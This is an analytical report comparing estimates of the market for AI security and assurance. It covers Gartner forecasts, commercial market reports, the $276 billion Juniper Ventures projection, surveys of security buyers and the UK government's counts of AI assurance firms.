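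Five of the six figures for 2024 fall between $1.9 billion and $2.5 billion, but this agreement is weak confirmation because two of the publishers divide the market very differently. Grand View Research found that software on customers' own servers had the largest share in 2024, and that IT and telecommunications firms were the largest buyers. For 2025, Global Market Insights puts such software at 27% of the market and cloud software at 58%. It attributes 28% of spending to banks, insurers and other financial firms, and 15% to IT and telecommunications firms. Two separate counts would be unlikely to reach similar totals from such different parts. The publishers may have used one another's headline figures as a guide, though that is only a suspicion.

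Some of the apparent agreement is one estimate published under several names. In May 2024 Communications Today's *Global AI trust, risk, and security market to hit $7.44b by 2030* credited its forecast to Research and Markets, but the total and much of the wording match Grand View's report. A year later, GlobeNewswire's *AI Trust, Risk and Security Management Trends Analysis and Growth Forecasts, 2025-2030* (2025) still put the 2030 total at $7.44 billion, and gave $2.34 billion for 2024. The earlier article's growth rate of 21.3% implies the same 2024 figure. The estimate for 2024 was therefore the same as the earlier forecast, even though companies were rapidly adopting chatbots that year.

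Market Research Future's total is eight to ten times as large as the others, yet its growth rate is almost the same as Grand View's. The most likely reason for the larger total is the amount of revenue it attributes to large technology companies. It names IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and similarly large companies as the major players, and a small change in the share of their sales counted as AI TRiSM would outweigh the startups' revenue.

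Even the lower estimates depend on such choices. Global Market Insights gives IBM 10.98% of the market in 2025, or about $280 million, while Gartner's figures imply that buyers spent only $155 million on AI governance platforms from all vendors that year. IBM's share comes partly from OpenPages, an older product for managing corporate risk, so its size depends on how much of OpenPages counts as AI governance. The ten companies Grand View profiles include AT&T, SAP and Moody's Analytics, but none of the AI security startups.

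Older products also explain why these forecasts start higher than Gartner's and grow more slowly. Grand View Research offers yearly figures back to 2017. The Business Research Company says the market grew by 17.54% a year from 2019 to 2024, which implies about $1.1 billion in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Much of that must have been data protection, model monitoring and similar software later put under the new label. The slower growth leads to a contradiction in 2027, when Grand View's projected growth brings AI TRiSM to about $4.1 billion, while Gartner expects $4.8 billion for securing AI, which looks like the narrower category.

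MarketsandMarkets gives a larger figure for one part of AI TRiSM than for all of it. Its *AI Model Risk Management Market* (2024) valued model risk management at $5.7 billion in 2024, but the publisher puts the whole of AI TRiSM at $3.09 billion in 2026. Publishers also disagree about the size of a single part. *Global Ai Explainability And Transparency Market 2026-2030* predicts an increase of $10.3 billion over five years at 16.6% a year, which implies a market of $8.9 billion in 2025. Global Market Insights values explainability at $459 million that year, about a nineteenth as much.

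A market's name can also mislead readers about what it includes. Global Insight Services' *AI Safety Tools Market Analysis and Forecast to 2035* puts "AI safety tools" at $4.2 billion in 2025, nearly three times Gartner's implied figure for securing AI. Stratistics MRC (2026) estimates the "AI risk management" market at $11.8 billion in 2026, but defines it as software and advice that use machine learning to manage financial, operational and other business risks. That definition could cover a bank's credit-scoring system, even if the system doesn't make any AI safer.

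### The $276 billion forecast

The largest forecast comes from the 2024 AI Assurance Technology report, which had the market growing from about $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Juniper Ventures, an investment firm, did the modelling. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), in *Assuring growth*, a British policy briefing, adopt the report's definition: software, hardware and services that help organisations manage risks from AI. They sort these into five areas:

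- alignment techniques
- security for AI systems and the hardware they run on
- auditing tools
- tools for managing risk
- digital authentication, such as marks that identify AI-generated content

This is wider than Gartner's definition of securing AI. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways include tamper-proof enclosures for chips and moderation of AI-generated content among their own examples. They also explain that the category covers technologies that "do not yet exist or are still in their infancy". Nobody could therefore have reached $276 billion by adding up the sales of existing companies. Existing sales could supply the starting figure at most, and an assumption about growth has to supply the rest:

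(276 / 1.63)^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 108%

The market would have to slightly more than double every year for seven years. From the same starting size, it would reach $112 billion in 2030 if it grew 83% a year, the rate Gartner gives for 2026. It would reach $35 billion at 55% a year, the average rate Gartner expects from 2026 to 2030, and $6 billion at Grand View's rate of about 21%.

Growth like that requires buyers to spend a much larger share of their AI budgets on assurance, and the forecast total depends on the assumption that they will. The total equals 4.6% of all the AI spending, including chips, that Gartner now expects in 2030, or 23% of the spending on AI software. It also equals about three quarters of Gartner's 2030 forecast for all information security spending.

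Juniper's 2023 figure of $1.6 billion is too small for a wider definition to explain the gap with Gartner. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways do list "defensive AI", meaning AI that protects businesses from cyberattacks, and including it could close much of the gap, since Gartner expects AI-amplified security and securing AI together to reach $221 billion in 2030. But AI-amplified security alone was already worth $10 billion in 2024, so Juniper's 2023 figure can't have included much of it. Adding it only to the final figure would make a change of definition look like growth.

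The 2030 forecast already looks much too high. If the market doubled at the rate the forecast requires, it would reach about $14.7 billion in 2026, five times Gartner's figure for securing AI and nearly four times the $3.95 billion that Global Market Insights gives for AI TRiSM. Authentication and content moderation explain some of the difference. The newer technologies explain little of it because, according to Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, most still need research funding before they can operate at scale.

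Juniper has an interest in a high number, because a forecast of $276 billion helps it attract founders and raise money. DNV, which has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund, says the firm invests exclusively in AI assurance. Juniper launched its first fund in 2024, the year of the report, and its holdings now include Apollo Research. *AI safety and entrepreneurship*, a directory for founders, lists Juniper as both an investor in safety companies and the report's publisher. The forecast could still be right, but Juniper's interest is a reason to ask for the model behind it.

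*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on AI audits in poorer countries, attributes the number to an "independent market study" without naming the investor, Juniper. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways did name Juniper, and used its total to calculate that British companies could earn almost $24 billion (£18 billion) a year by 2030 if Britain took the same share of the market as it has of cybersecurity, about 8.5%. The British government projects that the domestic assurance market will reach just over £6.5 billion by 2035. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways asked the government for £50 million in prizes and similar payments and £10 million in seed grants, but acknowledged that the return was hard to predict.

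### What outsiders can check

Gartner gives its clients enough detail to catch mistakes. Software Strategies Blog compared 13,489 rows of the September information security forecast with the June file and found that a summary table had attached some growth rates to the wrong categories. It also found that Gartner's note on AI-amplified security gives both $49 billion and $81 billion for 2026, although the second figure is for 2027. These checks show whether Gartner's numbers agree with one another, but not whether buyers spent the money, and the public announcement of the securing AI forecast doesn't include any vendor's revenue.

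The commercial publishers disclose less about their methods. Global Market Insights says it adds up company revenues collected in interviews, together with "production volume figures from manufacturers". Guardrails and governance software have no production volumes, so the description appears to be standard text. Its forecast is also inconsistent, because growth of 25.36% a year from $3.95 billion in 2026 would produce about $30 billion in 2035, not $24.45 billion. The stated rate produces the forecast only when applied from the 2025 figure of $2.55 billion. An earlier edition by Wadhwani valued the market at $2.1 billion in 2023, more than the new edition gives for 2024. Technavio's description of the AI TRiSM market includes an unrelated sentence about digital video broadcasting.

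The figures for Gartner's four named segments are the easiest to check, because the firm describes the products and lists many of their sellers in its customer-review directory. For example, an outsider could add up the AI revenue of the application security vendors and compare the total with the implied $279 million for 2025. This won't work for the $744 million of "other" spending, which is undefined.

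## What do buyers report spending on securing their AI systems?

The figures below come from surveys of buyers rather than analysts' outside estimates. The respondents, usually chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who run a company's security, report on their own budgets. Purchase orders and invoices would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them. Most of the published answers are about priorities, plans and shares of a budget, and hardly any give an amount in dollars.

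### Dedicated budgets

The largest survey to ask about AI security budgets was commissioned by a seller, the data-security company Thales. For its *2026 Data Threat Report* (2026), S&P Global's 451 Research questioned 3,120 security and IT professionals in 20 countries, all at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue. The survey found that 30% of organisations had a dedicated budget for AI security, up from 20% a year earlier, while 53% paid for it from their existing security budgets. If nobody gave both answers, 83% were paying for it in one of these two ways. The closest figure from the previous year's Thales survey is the 73% who were investing in AI-specific security tools with new or reallocated money, according to MSP Channel's *AI's fast-moving ecosystem is top GenAI-related security risk*.

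The 30% includes dedicated budgets of any size, so a bank with $10 million and a retailer with $30,000 for one pilot would both count. Some respondents may also have included spending on using AI for security, rather than on securing AI.

### Which budget pays, and is the money new?

The best evidence on where the money comes from is a survey not run by a software vendor. RH-ISAC (2026), a group through which retailers, hotels and restaurants share information about threats, surveyed 201 CISOs in December 2025 with IANS, a research and advisory firm. Of the 335 members invited, 193 responded, a high rate for executives. Only 8 of 300 non-members did, so the results mainly describe RH-ISAC's members.

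Nearly 90% of respondents to an RH-ISAC survey expected their organization's investment in AI-related security initiatives to rise over the next 12 to 18 months, and 43% expected a significant rise. Asked how these initiatives were affecting their overall security budget, 42% reported no meaningful effect, 28% said they were moving existing funds without adding any, and 26% reported a moderate increase. Among companies with at least $25 billion in revenue, 44% reported a moderate increase, compared with 21% of those below $2 billion.

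Spending on AI security can rise almost everywhere while many security budgets barely change because the sums are small. On Gartner's figures, buyers will spend about $1.3 billion more on securing AI in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to 0.6% of what they spent on all information security in 2025. A security budget growing by 4% could cover an increase of that size with most of its new money left over.

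Surveys give different figures for how fast security budgets are growing. *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* (Hildreth, 2025) put average growth at 4% in 2025, down from 8% in 2024. The consultancy BCG and GLG, a network of experts for hire, surveyed 302 security leaders in March 2026 and found 12% growth in 2025, above the 7% expected by the previous year's respondents (*Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster*, BCG, 2026). Asked how AI adoption would affect total security spending over three to five years, 49% expected a rise for one or two years and then normal growth, 18% expected money to move between categories with little net effect, and 15% expected lasting acceleration.

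Surveys of CISOs can miss AI security spending that other departments control. McKinsey's *Securing the agentic enterprise*, which draws on a survey of security buyers, describes security budgets moving into engineering and product teams. RH-ISAC found that some security leaders passed items such as compliance assessments to other business units, which then paid for them. AI governance platforms are probably suited to this arrangement too, because companies buy them largely for legal reasons. A CISO might also leave out a guardrail that a product team adds to its cloud bill. These surveys don't show how much legal departments or AI projects pay, so we don't know how much spending is missing.

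### Plans, pilots and purchases

ETR (2026), a firm that sells survey data to investors and technology companies, questioned 517 security-focused technology leaders worldwide. Of these, 59% planned to spend more on protecting large language models and generative AI, putting this category ahead of cloud security for the first time. ETR also reported that 54% were either already spending on AI-related security tools or planned to within six months.

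BCG separated the two by asking which capabilities organisations were "actively applying to secure AI systems, AI agents, or non-human identities" (accounts that belong to software). Respondents could mark each capability as not applicable, on their radar, in a pilot or in use.

| Control | Piloting | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Formal AI governance processes | 31% | 41% |
| Monitoring and logging of AI agents | 37% | 23% |
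| Monitoring of shadow AI | 24% | 19% |
| Guardrails for agents' actions | 34% | 17% |
| Prompt injection detection | 27% | 16% |
| Governance of non-human identities | 31% | 13% |

A further 44% said prompt injection detection was on their radar. If companies had been asked whether they were "using or considering" it, 87% would therefore have said yes, more than five times the share with the control in use. Of the ten controls on BCG's list, the average organisation was using about two and piloting two or three more.

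Only 70 of the 302 respondents answered this question, so the 16% represents about 11 people. The margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way. Companies may also not have bought what they report as "in use", since they can write a governance process themselves and build monitoring from free software.

Other surveys also suggest that adoption is at an early stage. ETR found that 20% of organisations had no security controls specific to AI agents, and only 3% had deployed such controls broadly in production. In Gartner's surveys, 16% of organisations enforced approval workflows for employees' use of outside AI applications, and half had no defined way of limiting what AI agents could access, according to a post that appears alongside Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast* (2026).

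Thales's respondents, by contrast, reported an average of six tools for securing AI applications, and 60% had five or more. This is hard to reconcile with BCG's results unless many respondents counted general products, such as data-loss prevention, that also cover AI. They may also have been unsure of the number, since only 39% were highly confident that they understood their data security tools.

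### How the sample and the wording change the answer

Respondents to three surveys answered almost the same question about whether security budgets would grow by 10% or more in 2026. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 74% of 750 IT decision-makers said yes in a survey commissioned by Exabeam, which sells security software. The share was 26% in ETR's survey and between 6% and 13% in RH-ISAC's, depending on company size.

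Some of this difference must be real, because tariffs and weak consumer confidence were squeezing the retailers in RH-ISAC's sample. Those pressures are unlikely to explain the gap between Exabeam and ETR, whose respondents came from many industries. A seller chooses whom to survey, what to ask and which answers to publicise, and it benefits when customers believe their competitors are spending more. Even an honest survey may overstate spending, because people who agree to a long questionnaire about security technology are probably more interested in buying it than those who decline.

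Investors have similar reasons to publish high numbers. Glilot Capital, a fund that backs cybersecurity companies, surveyed what CTech describes as "dozens" of senior security executives. They could choose up to two categories to fund from their 2026 budgets, and nearly 80% picked AI. That category was much broader than securing AI, since it included AI-driven defences and automation. A broad option attracts more votes than a specific one.

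Even large surveys can combine spending on AI for security with spending on securing AI systems. ICTbusiness' *Agentic AI Outpaces Growth Rates of Traditional GenAI* reports that the accountancy and consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,887 business and technology executives in 72 countries. SC Media's *AI-based security among top budget priorities* reports that 36% of them ranked AI among their top three priorities for cybersecurity budgets. Security leaders' favourite use was threat hunting, the search for intruders already inside a network, which is AI for security.

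Rankings of spending priorities are also weak evidence of how much buyers spend, because a company can rank security for AI first and still spend far more on firewalls. Security for AI came second among the spending priorities in Thales' survey, although only a quarter of respondents put it in their top three and 7% put it first.

### Many buyers, little money

The market for AI security can be small even when a high share of companies report "investing in AI security", because that share doesn't measure how much each company spends. In an invented example, 73% of a country's 10,000 large companies say in a survey that they are investing. That makes 7,300 buyers, but the market could still be small if each spends little.

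| What the company did | Companies | Average spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,700 | $0 | $0 |
| Switched on features it already had | 4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Bought one tool | 2,500 | $40,000 | $100 million |
| Bought several tools | 700 | $150,000 | $105 million |
| Built a large programme | 100 | $2 million | $200 million |
| All companies | 10,000 | $40,500 | $405 million |

The 100 biggest spenders account for half the market but only 1% of the companies. If 1,000 of the companies that spend nothing each spend $20,000 the next year, the share of companies that report spending in the survey rises from 73% to 83%, while the market grows by just 5%. If the 100 biggest spenders double their budgets instead, the market grows by half and the share stays at 73%.

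The row for existing features is probably important. Over two-thirds of the companies that prioritised AI security in Thales' 2025 survey had acquired tools from their cloud providers, which often sell guardrails cheaply or bundle them with other services. ETR found that the share of organisations expecting to add security vendors fell from 51% in 2024 to 35% in 2026, so more organisations may get AI protection as an extra from a supplier they already use.

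Thales' average of six tools leads to a similar conclusion. If each tool cost $50,000 a year, the price of the guardrail from the invented company Plover, an average organisation would spend $300,000 a year. Fewer than 9,500 such organisations would account for all of Gartner's $2.8 billion, and the world has many more companies with revenue above $100 million. Either most of the tools cost much less than Plover's guardrail, or respondents counted products that Gartner puts in other categories.

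### Do the reported budget shares match the forecasts?

Gartner's forecast for securing AI equals 1.1% of its $247.5 billion forecast for all information security in 2026. Survey figures on budget shares can be compared with this, although none measures exactly the same thing. McKinsey reports an average share. KPMG's *Balancing speed and safety* (2026) and EY's *Cybersecurity leaders investing in AI and agentic defenses* (2026) report how many companies exceed a threshold, which gives only a minimum for the average. In KPMG's survey, 70% of respondents gave more than 11% of their security budget to AI, so the average would be at least 7.7% (0.70 × 11%) even if everyone else gave nothing. In EY's survey, 9% gave at least a quarter of their budget, so the minimum is 2.3%. These calculations assume that every company's budget is the same size.

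| Survey | Respondents | What they counted | Share of security budget | Share of $247.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Buyers of security products | "AI solutions" | About 4% | $9.9 billion |
| KPMG | 310 US security leaders, revenue of $1 billion or more, October 2025 | "AI-related initiatives" | At least 7.7% | At least $19 billion |
| EY | 500 US security leaders, revenue of $500 million or more, December 2025 to January 2026 | "AI solutions for cybersecurity" | At least 2.3% | At least $5.6 billion |

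All three results are at least twice Gartner's $2.8 billion. EY's is the easiest to explain, because EY asked about using AI for security. KPMG's phrase, "AI-related initiatives", is broad and could include staff training or a chatbot for the security team.

McKinsey's 4% is harder to interpret because the firm describes it in two ways. The article refers to "AI solutions", but McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* (2026), a summary of the same findings, describes technologies "purpose-built to manage AI agents". If the figure covers AI solutions in general, it looks low, since Gartner expects AI-enhanced products and services to make up about 20% of security spending in 2026. If it covers only tools for managing agents, buyers already spend three and a half times as much on those tools as Gartner thinks they spend on securing all AI.

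Staff costs don't fully explain the gap. Gartner's total covers only purchases from vendors, while a CISO's budget also pays salaries, which took 32% of the average budget in RH-ISAC's survey. If that share held everywhere, security budgets worldwide would total about $364 billion, and 4% of that would be $14.6 billion. Unless staff took four fifths of the $14.6 billion, the remainder would still exceed Gartner's figure for AI security.

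The types of company surveyed explain more. KPMG and EY surveyed only large American businesses, which probably adopted AI earlier than most. If such companies accounted for half of the world's security spending and spent 4% of their security budgets on securing AI, while everyone else spent nothing on it, the total would be about $5 billion.

Imprecise answers could account for much of the rest. RH-ISAC's respondents put security at an average of 0.75% of revenue and IT at 3.9%, which implies that security takes about 19% of the IT budget. When asked for that share directly, they said 5.8%. RH-ISAC suggests that people estimated their answers, and that averaging the midpoints of wide brackets distorted the results. An error that large would match the gap between McKinsey's and Gartner's figures. Using midpoints can especially distort small shares. A CISO who spends 1% of the budget on securing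 AI and ticks a box marked "1% to 10%" is counted as spending about 5%.

For a retailer with $5 billion in revenue, the gap between Gartner's and McKinsey's figures is about $1 million. If the retailer matched RH-ISAC's average, its security budget would be $37.5 million. It would spend about $430,000 of that on securing AI at Gartner's 1.1%, enough for eight Plover subscriptions, or $1.5 million at McKinsey's 4%, enough for thirty.

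The gap between McKinsey's survey and Gartner's figures is wider in the forecasts. McKinsey's respondents expect the AI share to reach 15% in three years. Gartner's security forecast implies total spending of about $339 billion in 2029, and 15% of that is $51 billion. Its forecast for securing AI implies about $11 billion that year, or 3.3% of the total. That is less than the share McKinsey's respondents say they already spend.

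## What have government studies of the assurance market found?

The British government has tried to count the market's sellers rather than survey its buyers about their budgets. In late 2023 the technology ministry, DSIT, hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure Britain's market for AI assurance. A contract that appears to cover the study was worth £159,725 and ended in March 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2023), a government register of contracts.

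DSIT published the results in November 2024. Frontier estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and employed 12,572 people. It put their gross value added (GVA) at £1.01 billion.

### What the £1.01 billion includes

Only 84 of the 524 firms are specialists, which DSIT defines as companies that provide assurance as part of their core offering. Another 225 are AI developers, and 182 are diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other things. The remaining 33 are "in-house adopters", presumably companies that assure the AI they use in their own work. DSIT left out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not provide commercial services, but in-house adopters may not either. In *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, Frontier Economics describes the £1.01 billion as the contribution of "AI assurance activities", so the total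 may include some work that was not sold.

The specialists contribute £360 million in gross value added (GVA), or about £4.3 million each. DSIT says most of them are small or medium-sized, and many have fewer than ten staff. GVA across the whole market is about £80,000 per employee, and at that rate the average specialist would need 53 employees to produce £4.3 million. A few larger firms therefore probably account for much of the £360 million.

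Specialists and AI developers together employ 96% of the market's workforce. That leaves about 500 people across the 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, or two to three each on average. Frontier must have counted only a small fraction of these companies' staff, because any large consultancy or bank among them would have thousands of employees. Counting staff this way avoids the distortion that large companies cause in the commercial market reports.

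Developers are harder to measure than specialists. If specialists employ people in proportion to their GVA, they have about 4,500 staff and developers have about 7,600, or about 60% of the workforce. Much of the estimate would then depend on which of the developers' engineers were doing assurance rather than building the product, and an engineer who tests a model before release could be doing both.

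DSIT's main report puts GVA at £1.01 billion, with no range, and leaves Frontier's method to an annex. It does give ranges for firms' locations, such as 47% to 69% for London's share, a difference of about 115 firms. The uncertainty around the GVA figure is probably at least as wide, because it is harder to decide how much of a company's work is assurance than to find its address.

The figure measures gross value added (GVA), but ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountants' professional body, reports it as "estimated revenues of just over £1bn". Revenue must be higher, since GVA excludes what the firms spent on goods and services from other businesses. In the government's 2024 study of the whole AI sector, GVA was about 49p for each £1 of revenue. At that ratio, assurance firms would have had revenue of about £2.1 billion. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence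 sector study* from 2023 gives a lower ratio, 35p, which would put their revenue at £2.9 billion.

Either amount is more than three times the roughly $0.8 billion that Gartner's figures imply the world spent on securing AI in 2024. Britain's market cannot have been larger than the world's, so the British and Gartner figures must cover mostly different things. Audits, advice and training explain part of the difference because Gartner counts products. Testing by AI developers may explain more of it.

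### The comparison with other countries

DSIT also found that the British assurance market was bigger, relative to total GDP in 2023, than those of the United States, Germany and France. Britain's GDP was about £2.7 trillion, so assurance contributed roughly £1 in every £2,700. The American economy was about eight times as large, so Britain's assurance market would still be bigger relative to GDP even if America's were worth almost £8 billion.

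The main report does not give totals for the other three countries. Frontier may also have found small British firms more easily than small German or French ones, because it was working for a British ministry and could interview people in the British market. That would make Britain's lead look larger than it is.

No other government appears to have published a comparable total. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched a Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to develop common testing practices. The pilot paired assurance providers with organisations deploying generative AI, but it was not designed to measure the providers' revenue.

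### Why the official counts of firms differ

British officials have published at least five counts of firms that a reader could take for the size of the same industry.

| Firms | Published | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2023 | Specialised assurance companies in a study of the whole AI sector |
| 84 | November 2024 | Companies with assurance as part of their core offering |
| 524 | November 2024 | Those 84 plus AI developers, diversified firms and in-house adopters |
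| 66 | March 2025 | Firms active in the UK that secure AI systems, including 14 specialists |
| 161 | September 2025 | "UK-based assurance firms" |

DSIT treats the rise from 17 specialists to 84 in two years, equivalent to 122% a year, as evidence that the specialist market grew significantly. Some of the rise must be real, because ChatGPT gave many people a reason to start such companies. But the first number came from a study of AI firms of every kind, while Frontier searched specifically for assurance firms, and a dedicated search usually finds more. Frontier's estimate of recent growth in the market's GVA, discussed below, is less than a fifth of the 122% rate.

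The count of 66 comes from DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025), for which the research firm Perspective Economics looked for companies that protect AI systems from attack. There was no existing way to define such companies, so Perspective had to develop one:

1. It compared DSIT's lists of about 2,200 cybersecurity firms and 3,700 AI firms, and found 144 companies on both. Analysts read about these companies' products to learn what terms to search for.
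2. It searched business databases and the web with those terms, and checked investors' maps of the market. This produced a long list of 2,537 companies, covering software security as well as AI.
3. It cut the list to 303 candidates for securing AI and collected text from their websites. Only 268 had text that the researchers could use.
4. A large language model then looked for clear evidence that each firm protected AI systems, such as defences for training data. Researchers reviewed the process as well.

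Of the 66 firms that qualified, 14 focus exclusively on securing AI and 52 are broader cybersecurity companies. Firms that only used AI to improve ordinary security products did not qualify. The 14 specialists have a median of 16 staff in the UK. Half of them had raised outside investment, totalling £82 million between 2019 and 2024, of which £68 million came after the start of 2022. Harmonic Security, which protects companies' use of AI, raised £20 million, and Mindgard, which began at Lancaster University, raised more than £9 million.

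Perspective explains that the 84 assurance specialists were identified using broader terms, such as "AI governance" and "responsible AI". The 84 could include a company that checks recruitment software for bias but does no security work, and the 66 could include a firewall company that also protects chatbots but offers no audits. The studies also define "specialist" differently. In the Frontier study, assurance only has to be part of a company's core offering, whereas Perspective's 14 firms do nothing but AI security. The counts may overlap, so adding 66 to 84 would not give a total for both industries.

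Perspective also calls its approach experimental and advises readers to treat the data as "informative only", because classifying a company requires subjective judgement. Websites are an uncertain guide to business, because a security company can add a page about protecting language models long before anyone buys the service.

The figure of 161 appears in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for increasing the supply of independent assurance. The roadmap also gives the total of 524. DSIT attributes the 161 to its November 2024 analysis, but no combination of the four groups in that analysis adds up to 161. "UK-based" may mean companies with a British head office, which would exclude foreign firms that operate in the UK. The term could also refer to independent providers, the subject of the roadmap. Unless DSIT defines it, the number can't reliably be used to measure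 growth from 84.

An earlier study by Frontier and the research company glass.ai for the Open Data Institute counted firms in "data assurance", a different industry from AI assurance. It found 890 firms with 30,000 staff, and the UK government cited data assurance as an example of a healthy assurance industry. The count is larger than the one for AI assurance, as expected, because companies need to check their data whether or not they use AI.

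The government's annual *Artificial Intelligence sector study*, from BIST, now extends to 2025 and tracks employment, revenue, GVA and investment across the whole AI sector, so it does not replace these counts. Big companies shape its results. The UK government found that diversified companies generated 96% of the sector's revenue growth in 2024, while revenue at dedicated AI companies rose by only 9%. Applying the sector's overall growth of 68% to small assurance firms would therefore be a mistake. In June 2026 officials and industry groups were still quoting Frontier's £1.01 billion as the size of the assurance market.

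### Two projections for 2035

In 2024 DSIT projected that assurance could reach £6.53 billion of GVA by 2035. A year later it raised the possible total to £18.8 billion. Measured from £1.01 billion in 2024, these totals require the following annual growth:

(6.53 / 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 18.5%

(18.8 / 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 30.4%

For the lower projection, Frontier assumed that the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of its present barriers remained. The minister's foreword makes this sound more conditional, describing growth beyond £6.53 billion "if action is taken". In Frontier's account, the market would reach that amount without the government's help but would need it to grow further.

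The higher projection depends on removing barriers to the widespread adoption of AI. This depends on the customers' industries as much as on the assurance industry, because a hospital that does not use AI has no AI systems to audit. DSIT's roadmap gives no calculation for the £18.8 billion, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from wider use of AI and how much from companies spending a larger share of their AI budgets on assurance.

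People have already begun to confuse the conditions behind the two projections. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an announcement from the professional body for IT, gives the £18.8 billion projection but also includes a prediction from a representative of the trade association techUK that the market will grow sixfold if barriers are addressed. Sixfold growth matches the £6.53 billion that Frontier expected with many of the barriers still in place, whereas £18.8 billion would be almost nineteen times the 2024 figure.

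The starting date is also uncertain. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) dates Frontier's assessment to May 2024, so the assessment probably used company data from 2023 or earlier. Adding one year to the period lowers the required rates to about 17% and 28%.

Cybersecurity is a useful comparison because it is an older industry with similar customers. It contributed nearly £4 billion to the British economy in 2019, and DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) puts its GVA at about £9.1 billion. If the latest figure is for 2025, the industry grew by just under 15% a year. At that pace, AI assurance would reach about £4.6 billion in 2035. To reach £18.8 billion, it would have to grow twice as fast as cybersecurity did, for eleven years, and it would then be twice as large as the whole British cybersecurity sector is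 now.

Assurance starts from a much smaller base than cybersecurity, so it could well grow faster for a few years. DSIT's other evidence for this is mixed. It sensibly points out that demand for assurance should follow the use of AI. But it also cites a prediction that the British AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035, more than five times the $184 billion it gives for the world market in 2024. It reports that 80% of the specialists show "growth signals", but the main report doesn't define these signals.

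### How much demand goes unmet?

Frontier estimated a gap of between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion between the market's turnover and what customers might spend. If turnover was £2.1 billion, as the sector-wide ratio suggests, potential spending would be between £3.1 billion and £7.1 billion. Like a total addressable market, this is a hypothetical amount, not money that customers have budgeted. In its summary, Frontier attributes the view that the market is below its potential partly to its interviewees, some of whom may have hoped to sell more.

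DSIT's survey gives a better idea of why companies do not buy assurance. DG Cities, a consultancy, questioned 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Almost all of them knew of risk assessments (98%), performance tests (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%), model cards, which describe a model and its limits (37%), or red-teaming (35%), so firms that sell red-teaming first have to explain what it is. The best-known methods existed long before modern AI, and companies often carry them out themselves.

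Only 44% of respondents felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules, and 43% said they had a limited understanding of both British and foreign regulation. This uncertainty could help auditors win customers who need advice, but it could also hurt sales if companies wait for clearer rules before buying. Frontier found that most users of assurance bought it to protect their reputations, which suggests that companies without a public profile have less reason to buy it.

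Frontier identifies four barriers, which it draws from economic theory:

- **Information asymmetry:** the seller knows more than the buyer. A company that can't tell a careful audit from a superficial one may choose the cheaper of the two, and careful auditors then lose business.
- **Positive externalities:** other people benefit without paying. When a hospital pays to test a diagnostic system, its patients benefit, and so do other hospitals if the supplier fixes the fault. The hospital weighs only its own gain and buys less testing than would be best for everyone.
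- **Uncertainty about the AI market:** a company may hesitate to pay for an assessment that new technology or rules could soon make obsolete.
- **Coordination failure:** everyone would gain from common standards, but no firm wants to adopt one that its customers and rivals may ignore.

DSIT's roadmap has another list of four barriers, which are more practical: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Small assurance firms in particular struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and governance. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, found that firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. Auditors need to see their clients' training data, models or records, which the clients may regard as trade secrets. Some clients don't keep the necessary records.

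The lack of access favours AI developers, who can already examine their own models. DSIT suggests this may be why they are the largest group of suppliers. But members of the public in DSIT's focus groups cared as much about who did the checking as about how it was done, and they did not trust assurance from a developer that stood to profit.

DSIT also raises doubts about the quality of what customers get, citing a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics that could cause harm. The roadmap warns that as many as 38% of tools "may utilise" such metrics. That is a stronger claim than the original finding, because a tool can mention a metric without relying on it. Customers have few ways to check quality. In September 2025 none of the existing certifications of competence in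 AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body.

Experienced users of AI may not buy assurance from outside companies. Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 people from British defence and security organisations and their suppliers. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there was hardly any outside market for assurance, so they built their own teams. They still do most of the work themselves and buy tools only for specialised tasks, though outside products are now available. The armed forces, which are short of technical staff, described outside help as critical. Police forces asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, to test live facial recognition, and NPL subcontracted a private company. Secrecy narrows the market further, because police forces that can't describe their needs openly go back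 to the same few vetted suppliers.

### What the government has done since

In the roadmap, DSIT considered three ways to show customers which assurance to trust: certifying individual professionals, certifying methods, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with individuals. Standards for methods are still developing, and certification can be slow. DSIT cites an older scheme for security products in which approval took six months to a year on average and the cost put many firms off.

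In June 2026 DSIT launched a consortium, led by BCS for an initial term of one year, to develop the assurance profession. Its tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that different jobs require and work out what information auditors need from clients. A certificate would come later. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) expects auditing to come first, and acknowledges that customers want assurance but "the profession to deliver it credibly does not yet" exist. techUK leads the consortium's industry group, so this is a fairly candid assessment of its own members' market.

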